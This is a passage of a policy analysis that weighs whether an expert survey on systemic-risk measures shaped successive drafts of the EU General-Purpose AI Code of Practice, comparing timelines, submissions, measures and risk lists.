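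Ziosi was one of the nine people who led the groups on systemic risk, and she also responded to the survey. She therefore knew the questions, but not necessarily the results before publication. Her answers could hardly have changed the ratings, since she was one of 76 respondents. If her views appeared in both the survey and the Code, that would show she was consistent, not that the survey had influenced her.

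If the survey influenced the Code, it most likely did so through Anderljung. He probably read the paper before it came out, and his group covered independent testing, incident reporting, whistleblowing and internal governance, all of which the experts rated highly. He also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did the survey's co-author Noemi Dreksler. But he hardly needed the survey to learn about these measures, because he and Dreksler had co-authored *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, an earlier expert survey that was one of the sources for the later survey's list of measures.

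Such overlaps are likely in a small field. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, calls the drafting "a highly expert-driven process" and notes that few people know about risk management for the most advanced AI. A search for 76 specialists would probably reach some of the same people as a search for thirteen drafters.

### When the drafters could have used it

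The paper and the first draft of the Code are both dated 14 November 2024, so the published paper cannot have shaped that draft. The draft already had measures on independent testing, incident reporting, whistleblowing, internal governance and conditions for stopping.

The results could have reached the drafters earlier another way. The experts answered in August, and the AI Office's consultation stayed open until 18 September, according to COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), a copy of the consultation form. The authors could have put early results in a submission, or a reviewer could have passed on what he had read, but there is no evidence that either happened.

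Participants had two weeks after the paper came out to use it in their comments on the first draft, which were due on 28 November. The official form, the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), let them choose which sections to comment on, so someone interested only in outside audits could have cited the ratings there. The second draft followed on 19 December, according to a participant's chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The chairs warned that they had had little time for specific feedback and expected significant changes later.

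About seven months passed between the second draft and the final Code. Participants could comment on the second draft until 15 January 2025 and on the third until 30 March. If the survey had much effect on the text, it was probably in this period.

### What else reached the drafters

The survey had a great deal of competition. In the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, the chairs counted these submissions:

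| Round | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting, closed in September 2024 | 427 |
| Feedback on the first draft | 354 |
| Feedback on the second draft | 336 |

The total is 1,117, although many organisations probably took part more than once. The chairs also met representatives of EU member states and the European Parliament, and the AI Office gave them legal advice. Model providers had their own workshops, more than ten according to Campos.

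Companies could therefore argue their case in person and then in writing. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of providers thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft and acknowledged some clarifications in the second. Other participants disliked the direction of the text. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, objected that the third draft had moved further from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights.

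It is hard to isolate the effect of one contribution among so many. If a company, a think tank and a professor all ask for clearer rules on auditors, and the professor cites the survey, all three requests or none of them may have influenced a later change.

### Why matching measures prove little

Uuk and colleagues took their measures from existing research, policies and guidance, and some of the drafters' sources were of the same kind. The AI Act also told the drafters to take international approaches into account. For several of the experts' favourite measures, it is easy to find a source that is older than the survey:

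| Measure | Earlier source available to the drafters |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Article 55 of the AI Act |
| Whistleblower protection | Article 87 of the AI Act |
| Internal governance | Recital 114 of the AI Act, which mentions "accountability and governance processes" |
| Independent testing | The G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| Thresholds for stopping | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments |

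The word "intolerable" appears in both the survey and the first draft of the Code, but this does not show that one shaped the other. The survey included "intolerable risk thresholds", and the first draft asked companies to define a level at which risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards. The Seoul commitments, which the chairs named as a source, use the same word. The chairs changed it to "unacceptable" in the second draft.

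Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little such matches are worth:

new odds of influence = old odds × (chance of a match if there was influence ÷ chance of a match if there was none)

Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that the survey influenced the Code, which is odds of 0.25. Since the measures were already well known, the Code might include any one of them with a probability of 95% if the survey had influence and 90% if it had none. Eight matches would then multiply the odds by

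(0.95 ÷ 0.90)⁸ ≈ 1.54

which raises the belief from 20% to about 28%. Even that is too much, because the calculation treats the eight matches as independent. One match on something peculiar to the survey would count for far more. If its probability were 50% with influence and 5% without, it alone would raise the belief from 20% to about 71%.

All these figures are invented, but they suggest that the best place to look for the survey's influence is in how the drafters changed the measures after the ratings came out, since the ratings were its main new contribution.

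### Whether later drafts followed the ratings

If the ratings had guided the drafters, one would expect the measures with the most support to become stronger, or at least to survive better than the others. The second draft is useful for checking this because the chairs explained many of their changes. The table compares it with the first draft for five measures, ordered by their highest agreement rate in the survey:

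| Measure | Change in the second draft | The chairs' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting (91%) | Companies no longer had to report near misses, only "encouraged" to | The first draft had been inconsistent |
| Independent audits (87%) | Required only if a company could not show that its model added no new risk, or lacked the expertise to assess it | Providers feared unnecessary work and a system of prior approval; others wanted strict rules |
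| Risk assessment before release (86%) | Companies could send the AI Office their report on the day of release instead of earlier | Providers feared that the AI Office would seem to be approving models |
| Governance structures (79%) | More detail, including a chief risk officer and internal audit | Stakeholders had suggested strong oversight |
| Whistleblower protection (75%) | More detail on channels and retaliation | Stakeholders had asked for the main duties of EU whistleblower law |

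The three measures with the highest rates lost something, while the two with lower rates gained. If the drafters had followed the ratings, one would expect roughly the opposite.

Five measures are too few to establish a pattern, and the test is crude. The ratings don't show how many experts cared about near misses or the date of a report. The first draft was also so short that almost any addition looks like progress. The second draft added a good deal of detail on incident reporting, including a list of what a report should contain.

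The gains did not last either. The third draft had no performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented that draft as more streamlined. LexisNexis' legal summary, *EU AI Act* (2025), describes a shift from prescriptive rules to expected results and a narrower role for third-party evaluations. In the final text, whistleblower protection was only an example of a healthy company culture.

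Other changes fit the ratings better. The final Code sets firm deadlines for incident reports and requires outside evaluation by default, with exceptions, whereas the second draft required it only in certain cases. But the security rules also became far more detailed, and advanced information security was not among the survey's eight priority measures. The drafters seem to have added detail where the law was clear and established standards existed, and to have given way where companies objected most.

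The survey may still have prevented larger cuts. Some stakeholders wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary, and the drafters did not go that far. A vice-chair who remembered that almost two-thirds of the experts had put independent audits in their top ten might have resisted that demand more firmly. Comparing drafts cannot rule this out, because it does not show which changes the drafters refused to make.

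### Two lists of risks

The Code's list of risks provides another test, because the drafters revised it several times. The survey covered four categories, and the final Code also names four risks that every company must consider, but they are not the same four:

| Survey | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
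| Harm to democratic processes | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| CBRN and other serious risks to health and safety | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN |
| Bias and discrimination | Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Not on the mandatory list |
| No separate category | Loss of control; automated AI research | Loss of human oversight, including automated AI research | Loss of control |

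Only CBRN is nearly the same in both lists, though the survey's category was wider. The survey's first category could include a power cut caused by a faulty model, whereas cyber offence concerns a model's ability to help with attacks. In the second draft, interference with critical infrastructure was a separate risk that companies only had to consider adding. Harm to democracy and manipulation overlap, but a model can manipulate people for money without affecting an election.

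The Code's list of risks was most similar to the survey's in the first draft, when the paper had just appeared. Every survey category then had a rough counterpart in the Code. By the final text, the drafters had removed discrimination from the mandatory list and kept loss of control, for which the survey has no direct ratings. The lists therefore became less alike during the months when the published survey could have influenced the Code. Their early similarity probably comes from Recital 110 of the AI Act, which mentions all of these subjects.

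The survey doesn't fully explain why discrimination was removed from the list. In their comments, experts often expected measures to work less well against bias than against CBRN risks, and a drafter might have concluded that the Code should concentrate on risks that companies can control. But the experts had similar doubts about harm to democracy, and manipulation stayed on the list.

The second draft offers a more likely explanation. The drafters said they selected risks that were specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, could cause harm quickly or irreversibly, featured in major international reports, and could be assessed by providers. Discrimination meets some of these criteria but is hard to call specific to the most advanced models, since much older and simpler software also discriminates. This may be why the drafters removed it. The criteria come from the AI Act and international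 practice, and none of them depends on how well mitigations work.

### How much influence is plausible

There is a reasonable case that the survey mattered. It was designed for the Code and came out when the drafters were asking for evidence. A vice-chair who worked on several of the experts' favourite measures had reviewed the paper, and another vice-chair had answered the survey. Companies were also pressing the drafters to weaken outside testing, so a clear result from 76 specialists would have been useful to anyone involved who wanted to keep that testing, though influence of this kind is rarely recorded in a citation.

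The case against a direct effect on the Code's text is stronger. The drafters already had the main measures before the paper came out, and they could have taken them from the Act and other sources they named. They cited stakeholder feedback when explaining their changes, and in the second draft they weakened parts of the three measures with the highest agreement rates in the survey. Their list of risks also became less similar to the survey's over time.

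The most likely explanation for the similarities is that a small group of specialists, working from the same laws and literature, produced both documents. The survey may have made some drafters more confident in measures they already favoured. A drafter's account of how they used the results would be much better evidence of influence than the similarities are, as would a submission that quoted the ratings and was followed by a matching change in the next draft.
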